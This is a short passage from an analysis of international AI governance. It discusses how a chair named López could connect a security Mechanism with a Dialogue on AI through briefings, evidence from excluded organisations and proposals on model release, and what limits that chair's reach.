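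López could make that effort without asking states to agree on any new text. Members of the scientific panel could tell the Mechanism's group on security challenges what AI agents can now do to a power grid. The Dialogue could hear from some of the 50 organisations that governments kept out of the Mechanism's plenaries, and include their evidence in its summary for delegates who had never met them. If a proposal on releasing models came up in the Mechanism, it could go to the Dialogue instead of being dropped.

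A chair can do only so much of this. States that value the Dialogue's non-military mandate may object if it starts to discuss cyberattacks by governments, and the governments that blocked those organisations may not welcome their views indirectly either. López will also chair only one more plenary of the Mechanism.
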